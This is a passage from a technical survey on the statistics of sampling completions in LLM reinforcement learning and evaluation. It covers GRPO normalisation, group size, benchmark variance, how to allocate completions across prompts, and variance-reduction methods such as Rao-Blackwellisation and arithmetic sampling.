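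The division also gives a lone pass a large advantage. If k of n completions pass, each pass has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 16 completions, where a lone pass gets 3.87 and a pass in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, they would get 0.94 and 0.5, a ratio of less than two. No pass in a group of n can get more than √(n − 1), so at n = 8 a pass on prompt B gets at most 2.65, while the true mean and standard deviation would give it 4.36.

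### Keeping or dropping the division

One reason to keep the division by the standard deviation is that it directs more training to prompts the model rarely solves. Bay and Yearick calculate that it raises the share of gradient weight on very hard and very easy Big-Math problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation, performance improved on the hardest prompts with GRPO but stalled on them with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant without the division. The division also makes rewards on different scales comparable, so GRPO's advantages are the same size whether a reward model grades from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

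Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also amplify noise. If eight completions are equally good and a judge's grades differ by about 0.01 at random, their advantages will be about as large as those of a group with real differences. The division also raises the weight of prompts the model nearly always solves, where there is little left to gain. A prompt solved 95% of the time gets the same weight as one solved 5% of the time. Leaving out the division trains the model directly for the highest average success rate.

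Wang and colleagues raise another objection for tasks where the model can guess. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a question with four options, so a single correct answer among 16 completions may well be luck, yet it gets an advantage of 3.87. They classify 56% of the problems in their MATH training set as having answers from a limited range. But according to their table, a random guess within that range would be right on only about 1.5% of all the problems, so blind guessing can't have a large effect there. A model that guesses common answers would do better. The checker gives lucky and reasoned answers the same reward whether or not the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation. The division affects only how strongly each group counts.

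They also compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO directly by training a half-billion-parameter model on MATH with n = 16. GRPO averaged 34.24% over eight benchmarks and Dr. GRPO 34.23%, up from 33.02% before training. DAPO, which keeps the division, averaged 36.27%, and their own method, which gives every pass the same advantage, averaged 36.61%. Judging by its scores, one benchmark appears to have only 64 questions, so a single answer there moves the average by 0.2 points. The comparison gives no reason to prefer either GRPO or Dr. GRPO, at least for small models.

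### Experiments on group size

Studies of group size reach different results partly because they hold different quantities fixed. A larger group reduces the noise, but it requires more completions if the number of prompts per step is fixed, and fewer prompts if the total number of completions is fixed.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 completions per prompt on 7-billion-parameter models. For the same number of distinct prompts, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. For the same amount of computation, small groups were better when the budget was low and large groups were better when it was high.

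The theory behind a universal best group size treats its constants as fixed, but the noise changes as the model learns, which may explain the apparent contradiction. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of mixed groups fell below 40% late in training. A larger group is more likely to be mixed, so the best size may well rise during a long run.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested group size in an unusual setting. Their method trains a model to write a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the increase in that token's log-probability compared with a prediction made without the thought. The overall scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were:

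| n | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41.38 |
| 8 | 41.95 |
| 16 | 42.17 |
| 32 | 41.75 |

Scores varied by only 0.8 points across group sizes, while lengthening the chain of thought from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the score from 11.50 to 42.17. These rewards are continuous and the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so unanimous groups and the arcsine objective aren't relevant here. Small groups probably hurt performance less in this setting than they would on hard pass/fail problems.

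Some researchers argue that two completions are enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper, "It Takes Two", in which groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. According to the guide, this is because GRPO works by contrasting better completions with worse ones, and larger groups dilute this signal with redundant pairs.

The pair formula doesn't support the claim about dilution. A group of 16 averages over 120 pairs, and averaging reduces noise without weakening the expected update. In the simple case above, with the total number of completions fixed, n = 2 gives less noise than n = 16 only if c₂ is less than 15 times c₁, so that differences between prompts matter a great deal. Two completions could still match 16 if noise wasn't limiting the result, as in the MATH runs. The two group sizes also have different objectives if the program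 divides by the standard deviation.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K learned faster with larger groups. Each update moved the parameters along only about two independent directions, whether the group had 2, 4 or 8 completions. Larger groups helped because they gave a better estimate of the difference between the average scores of passes and fails.

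*BroRL* (2025) argues for sampling hundreds of completions per prompt. Every update also changes the probability of completions that weren't sampled, and the paper's analysis shows that this can reduce the total probability of correct answers. The effect shrinks as the number of completions per prompt grows. In a simulation, large groups gave steadier updates and eliminated these drops. The simulation shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much it matters in a language model or whether dividing the same number of completions among more prompts would work better.

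In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues studied the critical size of the whole batch, beyond which a larger batch makes less efficient use of each completion. In their experiments, noise within prompts was larger than noise between prompts. Performance therefore depended approximately on the total number of completions, mn, however it was split between m prompts and n completions per prompt. This agrees with the flat middle of the table of errors, and it would explain why comparisons at a fixed total often find little difference. It can't hold exactly at very small n, where the group mean is a poor baseline.

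Noise can still dominate the gradient in very large batches. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) kept n = 8 completions per prompt and raised the number of prompts per step, m, from 64 to 1,024. The measured length of the gradient fell roughly as m^(−0.47), close to the m^(−0.5) that pure noise would give. This test can't separate the noise from sampling prompts from the noise from sampling completions, because both shrink at the same rate when only m changes.

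Few of these comparisons had enough training runs to detect a small difference. If accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of one point, an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference at the 5% significance level requires about 63 runs per group size. Zhou and colleagues had five runs on GSM8K and one on MATH.

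## Should a fixed budget buy more prompts or more completions per prompt?

A fixed budget should buy more prompts if the evaluator wants an average over many prompts, and more completions per prompt if the evaluator wants a reliable number for each one. Suppose the budget is 10,000 pass/fail completions and the prompts' success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling 10,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.005 for the average success probability, but almost no information about any single prompt. Sampling 100 prompts 100 times each gives a standard error of at most 0.05 for every prompt, but raises the standard error of the average to 0.029, nearly six times as large.

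The best group sizes in the previous section were well above one because a training batch needs several completions per prompt to form a baseline, which a benchmark average doesn't need.

### The variance of a benchmark average

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random from a large population and samples n completions of each. The choice of prompts and the sampling of completions then both add noise to the result. Write B for the variance of the true mean rewards between prompts, and W for the variance of rewards within a prompt, averaged over prompts. The observed average for a randomly drawn prompt has variance B + W/n. Averaging over m independent prompts divides this by m:

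variance of the benchmark average = B/m + W/(mn)

More prompts shrink both terms, while more completions per prompt shrink only the second.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the case where success probabilities are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. The second column below shows how the variance falls if the evaluator samples the same prompts more often. The third shows how it changes if the total number of completions stays fixed, so that a larger n means fewer prompts.

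| n | Variance with the same prompts | Variance with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| Very large | 0.33 | grows without limit |

With the same prompts, increasing the completions per prompt from one to two, four or six cuts the variance by 1/3, 1/2 or 5/9, respectively. More completions can never cut it by more than 2/3, because the remaining 1/3 comes from the choice of prompts.

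Extra completions still help when a benchmark has no more prompts. Miller considers two models that answer the same 198 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their success probabilities. He calculates that collecting ten completions per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. He uses 1/9 for the variance of the true differences between the models, but it should be 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. With 1,980 questions answered once each, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.1 points.

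To get the standard error from data, an evaluator should average the n rewards of each prompt, compute the standard deviation of those m averages (dividing by m − 1), and divide by √m. This includes both sources of error. Treating all mn rewards as independent gives a standard error that is too small.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, acknowledges this problem in its own results. It has 8,830 responses from eight model variants under three conditions, all with the same 350 prompts. Because the prompts repeat, the responses are worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the reported confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Comparisons between variants may need a smaller correction than averages do, because the difficulty of a shared prompt partly cancels out.

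### How large the two parts are

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates the error from choosing questions and the error from sampling answers on real benchmarks, mostly for differences between two models on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling one answer per question. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per question instead of using one would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

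For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the paper gives typical standard errors for the difference between two models with about 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as unrelated, one answer each | 6 |
| Treat the two scores as unrelated, many answers each | 4 |
| Compare question by question, one answer each | 4 |
| Compare question by question, many answers each | 1–2 |

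These figures overstate the value of repeated sampling for a single model's score, because taking differences removes much of the between-prompt variance. The paper also finds that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average accuracy, fits the spread of success probabilities well. For that distribution, B and W are equal, so repeated sampling of the same prompts could remove at most half the variance of a single model's score.

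The share of the noise that comes from sampling completions, rather than from the choice of questions, also depends on the sampling settings. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, sampling contributed more at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions contributed more at 0.2, though the total noise was about the same.

When n is small, the observed variance of the prompt averages overestimates B. If every prompt has a success probability of 0.5, B is zero, but averages of five completions still have a variance of 0.05. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of W/n from the observed variance, dividing by n − 1 when computing each prompt's variance. In a test with five answers per question on MATH500, leaving out this correction gave a relative error of about 70% for the difference between two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

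### Why one completion per prompt is best for an average

If the total number of completions is fixed at N and new prompts are available, the variance becomes (nB + W)/N. This is smallest at n = 1. Larger values of n multiply it by:

1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W)

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) use this result in LlMBO, a method that adjusts a handful of a model's parameters by trying out different settings. They score each setting on 256 random training prompts, with one completion per prompt. They also estimated ρ for ten models from the logs of GRPO runs with groups of four. Some of the results were:

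| Model | Pass rate | ρ | Variance multiplied by | Independent completions that four are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 1% | 0.03 | 1.09 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 0.09 | 1.27 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46% | 0.27 | 1.81 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% | 0.67 | 3.00 | 1.3 |

For the last model, one completion on each of 256 prompts gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Four completions on each of 64 prompts would give 5.2.

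Kulkarni and colleagues inferred ρ from the share of unanimous groups. If all prompts had the last model's average pass rate of 66%, 20% of groups would be unanimous, but 73% were. The low values of ρ are less certain because the observed and expected shares for DeepSeek-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by two percentage points or less.

### What the correlation means

The correlation ρ between completions of the same prompt arises because prompts differ in difficulty, not because one completion influences the next. Suppose half the prompts have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which gives a ρ of 0.64. If one completion of an unknown prompt passes, the prompt is probably an easy one, so a second completion will probably pass too. But if we already know that the prompt is easy, the second completion has a 0.9 chance of passing whether or not the first one passed.

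The variance multiplier therefore applies to an average over prompts. For a single prompt, n independent completions still give a standard error of σ/√n, whatever ρ is. The section on average reward has a multiplier of the same form, but it is for completions of one prompt that depend on each other, for instance through a shared document.

The same distinction applies to repeated grading. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. No number of ratings of the same item can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Ten ratings accurately show how the judge tends to rate that item, but if the judge consistently misreads it, further ratings repeat the error.

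### When new prompts are expensive or unavailable

One completion per prompt is best if a new prompt costs little more than another completion. That was the case for Kulkarni and colleagues, who had thousands of training problems to draw from. A new prompt can cost much more if an expert has to write it or somebody has to build a software environment for it. If adding a prompt costs c times as much as sampling a completion, the best number of completions per prompt is about:

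n = √(c · W/B)

If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, W/B is 2. If a new prompt also costs 50 times as much as a completion, the best n is 10.

If the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts, such as a company's 50 standard customer requests, the first term of the variance is zero. All the error then comes from sampling completions, and with the same number of completions for each prompt, the variance is W/(mn).

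### Choosing between system prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. *p1* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) studies why automatic searches for better system prompts often fail. These searches score each candidate by its pass rate, so they must tell real differences from sampling noise. If two candidates have pass rates of about 0.5 that differ by 0.05, each needs about 800 completions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

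For a fixed number of completions per candidate, the sampling noise was the same however they divided the completions among questions. The real differences between candidates did change. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a system prompt that helped with one question often hurt on another, so averaging over more questions made the candidates look more alike. They therefore looked for small sets of questions on which the candidates differed most, and trained on those with more completions each. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the results in percent were:

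| Training questions × completions of each | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| 30 × 1 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| 4 × 8 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| 2 × 16, first pair | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| 2 × 16, second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| 1 × 32, first question | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| 1 × 32, second question | 45.0 | 51.3 |

The improvement came from choosing questions that separate good candidates from bad ones, not from less sampling noise, since the total number of completions is nearly the same in every row. Finding such questions takes many completions per question. For their analysis of AIME, Gao and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 30 questions under each of 16 system prompts, more than 61,000 in total. They also subtracted the sampling noise from the observed differences, because otherwise questions with a success probability near 0.5 would seem more useful than they are.

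Such a pair of questions can't estimate the benchmark average. It helps only if the system prompts that do well on the pair also do well elsewhere, which can fail, as training on a single question shows. The benefit was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at most 1.4 points on AIME 2025. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, good system prompts tended to help on most questions. A search using 64 questions with two completions each gave 39.5%, while one question with 128 completions gave 35.4%, hardly better than the 35.0% without a search.

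### Giving some prompts more completions than others

The most efficient way to estimate the average reward over a fixed list of m prompts is to sample more completions for prompts whose rewards vary more, rather than the same number for each. A prompt whose completions all get the same reward needs very few. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward on prompt i and nᵢ its number of completions. The variance of the average is the sum of σᵢ²/nᵢ, divided by m². Adding one completion to prompt i lowers its term by about σᵢ²/nᵢ². At the best allocation this reduction is equal for all prompts, so nᵢ should be proportional to σᵢ.

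When 100 completions are divided between prompt B and a prompt with p = 0.5, the best split gives about 30 to prompt B and 70 to the other. This makes the variance of the average over the two prompts 13% lower than with 50 completions each. In general, the best allocation multiplies the variance of an equal split by (mean of σᵢ)² / (mean of σᵢ²).

| Success probabilities of the prompts | Variance saved by the best allocation |
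|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 7.5% |
| Beta distribution with both parameters 0.5 | 19% |
| 90% of prompts at 0.01, 10% at 0.5 | 43% |

The savings are small unless a few prompts account for most of the noise. They can be larger with graded rewards, because the standard deviations can differ by larger factors between prompts.

The evaluator doesn't know σᵢ and has to estimate it from a pilot sample. If the numbers of completions are typically off by 20%, the variance is only about 4% above the minimum, but errors of about 28% cancel the saving in the first row of the table. Even when rewards are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from eight completions has a standard error of 27%.

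For hard pass/fail prompts, a small pilot can also bias the result. Suppose prompt B has a success probability of 0.05, and an evaluator samples it eight times, stops if all eight completions fail, and otherwise samples 92 more. All eight fail 66% of the time, and the evaluator then reports zero. Averaged over many repetitions, the reported success probability is 0.019. One solution is to use the pilot only for planning, give every prompt at least one new completion, and compute the averages from the new completions alone. This removes the bias but leaves the pilot completions out of the averages. Adding an imaginary pass and an imaginary fail to each pilot also keeps its estimated standard deviation above zero.

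Training can call for a very different allocation. The training method RAFT samples n completions of each prompt and trains the model on the correct ones. With eight completions each, a prompt with a success probability of 0.9 supplies 7.2 correct completions on average, while prompt B supplies 0.4. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) builds on RAFT with GVM, which sets each prompt's number of completions according to how often the model succeeds and how large the gradients are.

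Suppose correct completions give equally noisy gradients on every prompt. A prompt with success rate p yields about np correct completions out of n, so its gradient variance is proportional to 1/(np) and the best n is proportional to 1/√p. Prompt B should then get about four times as many completions as the prompt with p = 0.9 for estimating the gradient, but about a quarter fewer for measuring the average reward.

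Yao and colleagues report that adding GVM to RAFT made it converge two to four times as fast on mathematical reasoning, with higher accuracy, and that adding it to GRPO gave similar improvements. The faster convergence saves less computation if GVM needs many extra completions to estimate the success rates.

### Sampling until the answer is precise enough

Another approach is to keep sampling each prompt until its margin of error is small enough, which suits an evaluator who wants equally reliable estimates for all prompts. The required n is proportional to σᵢ², not σᵢ, so noisy prompts get more completions than is best for estimating the average over prompts. For a fixed total number of completions, the variance of that average is exactly the same as if every prompt got the same number.

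Like stopping at the first pass, stopping at a chosen margin can bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator samples prompt B 20 times, stops if the textbook 95% margin is at most 0.1, and otherwise continues to 100 completions. Sampling stops after zero or one pass. With two or more, it continues, and the later completions usually pull the high estimate down. Low estimates don't get a similar correction because sampling has already stopped, so the average estimate is 0.036 instead of the true pass rate of 0.05. On easy prompts, the bias is upward. The two biases can partly cancel in a benchmark average, but not if most of the prompts are hard.

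Stopping early also produces false positives in comparisons. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference is about 19%. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.56 standard errors at every check brings that chance back to 5%, but reaching a given margin of error then takes about 1.7 times as many completions.

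To estimate a success probability, the evaluator can instead decide in advance how many passes to collect and sample until it has them. If it takes N completions to get s passes, where s is at least 2, then (s − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. Collecting ten passes on prompt B takes 200 completions on average. This method needs a cap for prompts that the model may never solve, and stopping at the cap brings back a small bias.

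An evaluator can also use a Bayesian interval to decide when to stop sampling. With a uniform prior, reaching a margin of 0.1 takes at least 16 completions, even if they all fail. The interval depends only on the prior and the numbers of passes and fails, so the stopping rule doesn't change it. If the prompts' success probabilities follow the prior, 95% of the intervals contain the true value on average, whenever the evaluator stops. This doesn't hold for each prompt separately, and it can fail for a whole benchmark if the prior is wrong, for example if a uniform prior is used when nearly all the prompts are very hard.

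## Can the same precision be had from fewer completions?

Fewer completions can often give the same precision. Some methods use probabilities that the model has already computed, some spread the completions out so that they overlap less, and some use information from other prompts or from earlier in training. How many completions they save depends heavily on the prompt and the statistic.

### Averaging over the tokens that weren't drawn

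To sample a token, a program computes the probability of every possible next token, but the plain estimate of the mean log-probability uses only the probability of the token drawn. Rao-Blackwellisation, a classical way of reducing variance, uses the whole distribution. At each position of a sampled completion, the evaluator replaces the sampled token's log-probability with the average log-probability over the next-token distribution, then adds up these averages. The sampled tokens still affect the estimate because they determine the distributions at later positions.

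Suppose a completion has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. After A, the second is C with probability 0.9 or D with probability 0.1, and after B, C and D are equally likely. The first token's distribution has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and the second token's has 0.33 nats after A and 0.69 after B.

| Completion | Probability | Minus log-probability | Sum of next-token entropies |
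|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| A, D | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.83 |
| B, C | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.19 |
| B, D | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.19 |

Both estimates average 0.90 nats, the true entropy. The replacement never causes bias, because the average used at each position equals the expected value of the term it replaces, given the text so far. The standard deviation for a single completion falls from 0.92 to 0.15.

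Rao-Blackwellisation can also raise the variance. Amini and colleagues state a theorem that it never does, but Re and colleagues refute this with a counterexample, and a similar one works with completions only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is A with probability 2/3 or B with probability 1/3, and that A is followed by C or D with equal probability, while B is always followed by C. All three completions then have probability 1/3, so the plain estimate always equals the true value, ln 3 = 1.10 nats. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 1.33 nats after A and 0.64 after B. The errors at the two positions cancel in the plain estimate because the likelier first token is followed by a less likely second one, but averaging at each position separately removes that cancellation.

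Re and colleagues also give a repair. Write X for the plain estimate and Y for the Rao-Blackwellised one. The combination X − α(X − Y) is unbiased for any fixed α, and its variance is lowest at:

α = covariance of X and (X − Y) / variance of (X − Y)

Y has no more variance than X exactly when this α is at least 1/2. In the counterexample α is 0, which gives the plain estimate. In the first example α is 1.12, and the standard deviation falls further, to 0.11. Because α has to be estimated, they use cross-fitting, which avoids bias by correcting each part of the sample with a coefficient fitted on the rest.

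### How much this saves

For a KL divergence, the replacement uses the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, so the estimate can't be negative. Amini and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the model before that training averaged 6.76 nats over 512 prompts. The replacement reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11 with one completion per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten, roughly as much as doubling the number of completions would. These figures appear to be for the average over all the prompts. If so, the standard deviation for a single prompt with one completion would be about 3.6 nats without the replacement.

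Schulman's version of the estimate averaged only 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54 at n = 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability, but missing the rare, very large values described earlier would also lower the average.

They also used the method to compute the gradient of the drift penalty in training. Rewards and divergences varied less across five repeated runs than with the plain estimate. They then trained 18 models with each method at different penalty strengths. Rao-Blackwellised training produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence.

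Re and colleagues tested entropy, KL divergence and several related measures, and found lower variance in every configuration. In the best case, the reduction was equivalent to taking 17 times as many completions. The counterexample therefore seems to matter little in practice.

The method does not reduce the variance that comes from differences between whole completions, though. For prompt A, the standard deviation is 20 nats. Token sampling alone would give about 15 nats, and variation in length accounts for most of the remaining variance. If every next-token distribution has the same entropy, removing the token-sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of about 13 nats, so 44 completions give the precision of 100. With 10,000-token completions whose length varies by 9%, the method would remove only about 1% of the variance. It helps more when the length is fixed. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding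 of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), which estimates the entropy of a fixed number of upcoming tokens, reports very low variance with only two to four continuations.

The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the model, but storing the full distributions can be a problem. With 50,000 possible tokens and two bytes per number, the distributions for one 1,000-token completion take 100 megabytes. An evaluator who needs only the entropy can compute it during sampling and store one number per position. Comparing two models is harder if they run in separate programs. *KDRL* (2025) keeps only the second model's most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, which changes the quantity being estimated. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums exactly over the most probable tokens and draws one extra token to represent all the others, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

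The same idea works for rewards, given a way to predict the final reward from an unfinished completion. The estimate starts with the prediction for the empty completion. At each position, it adds the average prediction over possible next tokens, minus the current prediction. For the end token, it uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. If they are perfect, every added term is zero and one completion gives the true mean reward.

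Some quantities are easy to predict well. To estimate how often a word occurs, the evaluator can add up the word's probability at each position instead of counting its appearances. For counts and frequencies of short word sequences, Re and colleagues report a median variance reduction of about 99% after allowing for the extra computation. They report a reduction of 36% for the chance that a detector recognises a watermark in the text, and 12% for the probability of a rare event, where they added learned predictions to importance sampling. Predicting whether a half-finished proof will turn out correct is much harder, so the reduction is probably smaller for pass/fail checks on reasoning.

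### Sampling without repeats

If a model has only a few likely answers, independent completions often repeat one another, and a repeat gives no information about the other answers. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) shows how to draw n different completions in a single pass.

In principle, the program adds independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of every possible completion and keeps the n completions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing n completions one at a time, removing each one and rescaling the remaining probabilities before the next draw. Listing every completion is impossible, so the program builds them token by token. The highest total among all completions that begin with a given partial text also has a Gumbel distribution, so the program can draw that maximum directly. It then draws a maximum for each possible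 next token, constrained so that the largest equals the one already drawn for the partial text. At each step, it needs to extend only the n partial texts with the highest maxima.

Such completions need unequal weights, because likely ones appear at most once. In the Jupiter example from the start, the plain average of two different answers has an expected value of 1.18, not the true 1.30. The correct weight is the completion's probability P divided by its chance of being included:

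weight = P / (1 − exp(−exp(ln P − κ)))

Here κ is the highest total among the completions left out of the sample. The weighted sum is unbiased but noisy. Dividing it by the sum of the weights reduces the noise but adds a slight bias.

Kool and colleagues estimated the average quality score and entropy of a translation model's output for three sentences. At temperatures below 0.5, the steadier weights gave clearly lower variance than independent sampling, but at 0.5 the variance was about the same. The benefit comes from avoiding repeats, so it disappears for prompts like prompt A, which never produces the same completion twice.

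Ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts without adding noise, also avoids repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, used it to measure how much a model's short answers agree, and got less variable and more useful uncertainty scores on six sets of questions. Beam search has no random sampling error, but the answers it misses cause a bias. If the answers found hold 95% of the probability and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their probability-weighted average is off by at most 0.05. Independent sampling needs 100 completions for a standard error of 0.05 when p = 0.5. But for long completions, the texts found by beam search may hold almost none of the probability.

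### Spreading completions evenly

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that gives each possible completion its own interval between 0 and 1, whose length equals the completion's probability. A number between 0 and 1 then selects the completion whose interval contains it. The program finds that completion token by token, by dividing the current interval among the possible next tokens and moving into the piece that contains the number.

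With independent random numbers this is ordinary sampling. The improvement comes from spacing the n numbers evenly, shifting them all by the same random amount, and subtracting 1 from any that pass 1. Each number is still uniformly distributed, so each completion has exactly the model's distribution and the unweighted average remains unbiased.

In the Jupiter example, Jupiter occupies 0 to 0.5, jupiter 0.5 to 0.8 and Saturn 0.8 to 1. Two numbers half a unit apart always select Jupiter exactly once. The other answer is jupiter 60% of the time and Saturn 40% of the time, so the average reward is 1.5 or 1.0. This average has the correct expected value of 1.3, and its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.305 for two independent completions.

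The usual error formulas no longer work, because completions that share a random shift aren't independent. Here the sample variance, dividing by n − 1, averages 1.10 although the true variance is 0.61, and the usual standard error is about 0.74 when the real one is 0.24. On other prompts, the formula could understate the error. An evaluator with a budget of 100 completions can draw ten sets of ten, each with its own random shift, and compute the standard error from the ten averages. This loses some of the gain in precision, because the sets are independent of one another. Sampling without repeats also requires repeated batches to estimate the error, since those rewards aren't independent either.

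Vilnis and colleagues tested their sampling method on translation and summarisation with a small model, T5-base. With about 16 completions, the method halved the standard deviation of the estimated quality score compared with independent sampling, which would need four times as many completions to match that precision. The advantage was clearest at low temperatures.

Prompt A would benefit much less. Sixteen evenly spaced numbers split the line into pieces of length 1/16, which corresponds to ln 16 = 2.8 nats. At 1.5 nats per token, that is enough to spread the completions across the choices for the first two tokens, but later tokens are almost as random as before. With a model that is nearly certain of most tokens, at 0.2 nats each, the spread would cover about the first 14. The method therefore helps most when a completion's opening largely decides its reward.

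### Tests on reasoning problems

Spreading completions out also makes it more likely that at least one passes. Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, found that arithmetic sampling raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 5 points when the most common answer in the sample was used as the final answer. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, found that evenly spread samples reached the same pass@k with 25% to 47% fewer completions on four reasoning benchmarks.

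Such gains are limited because, if each completion passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n passes is at most np, however the program coordinates them. The table shows this limit for n = 8.

| p | Chance of a pass, independent completions | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 40% |
| 0.125 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 100% |

The possible gain is largest when np is about 1. On prompt B, 20 independent completions contain at least one pass 64% of the time. A perfect method would need 13 completions to match that, 35% fewer. Li and colleagues report that their samples often nearly reached the limit.

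When they used these samples in GRPO, the model reached the same performance in half the training steps. They attribute the speedup to more groups containing a pass. Based on the table, that can't explain much of the speedup on prompts with a very low success probability, but it could on moderately hard ones.

Formulas that assume independent completions need replacing here too. The usual estimate of pass@k treats every subset of k completions as a fresh sample, but most subsets of an evenly spaced set aren't evenly spaced. Li and colleagues use only those that are. From eight completions, taking every second one gives two valid sets of four, whereas the usual formula would use all 70 subsets of four. Using the average reward of the other completions as a baseline in training also introduces bias, because that average is related to the completion whose reward it is subtracted from. Li and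 colleagues found that this bias made little difference in practice.

### Borrowing from other prompts

If a hard prompt produces no passes in eight completions, the results of other prompts help show how close to zero its success probability is likely to be. Shrinkage moves each prompt's average towards the average of the whole batch:

estimate = (1 − λ) · prompt average + λ · batch average

The best λ for a typical prompt is (W/n)/(W/n + B), where W and B are the within-prompt and between-prompt variances from the previous section. The averages move further when they are noisy and less when the prompts differ widely.

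Suppose the batch's success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 2, which has a mean of 0.2. Then λ is 0.24 for n = 8, and an average of 0 becomes 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, close to prompt B's true success probability of 0.05. The closeness is partly luck, as the results over all possible samples show.

| Batch | λ | Estimate after 0 passes in 8 | Average estimate for prompt B | Root-mean-square error |
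|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Mean 0.2 (Beta 0.5 and 2) | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Mean 0.5 (uniform) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.109 |

In the uniform batch, shrinkage gives the same estimates as the uniform prior described earlier. It therefore makes prompt B's estimate worse, although it reduces the average error over all prompts. If all prompts have the same n, shrinkage doesn't change the benchmark average, so it is useful only for estimates of individual prompts.

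*Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies the same formula to baselines in training. Some methods use each prompt's own average and others use the batch average, and a mixture of the two gives a smaller expected error in the baseline. Bias matters less here than in measurement, because if the baseline leaves out the completion being scored, its error only adds noise. But the possible benefit is also small unless there are few completions. In the simple case from the section on reinforcement learning, even using the true mean as the baseline would lower the variance of the update by only an eighth at n = 8, though by half at n = 2.

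### Keeping a discounted record

Training usually goes through the same prompts several times, so earlier rewards for a prompt are another source of information. They come from an older version of the model and should count for less. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep two running counts for each prompt, both starting at 1. At each visit, they multiply the old counts by a discount λ between 0 and 1 and add the new results:

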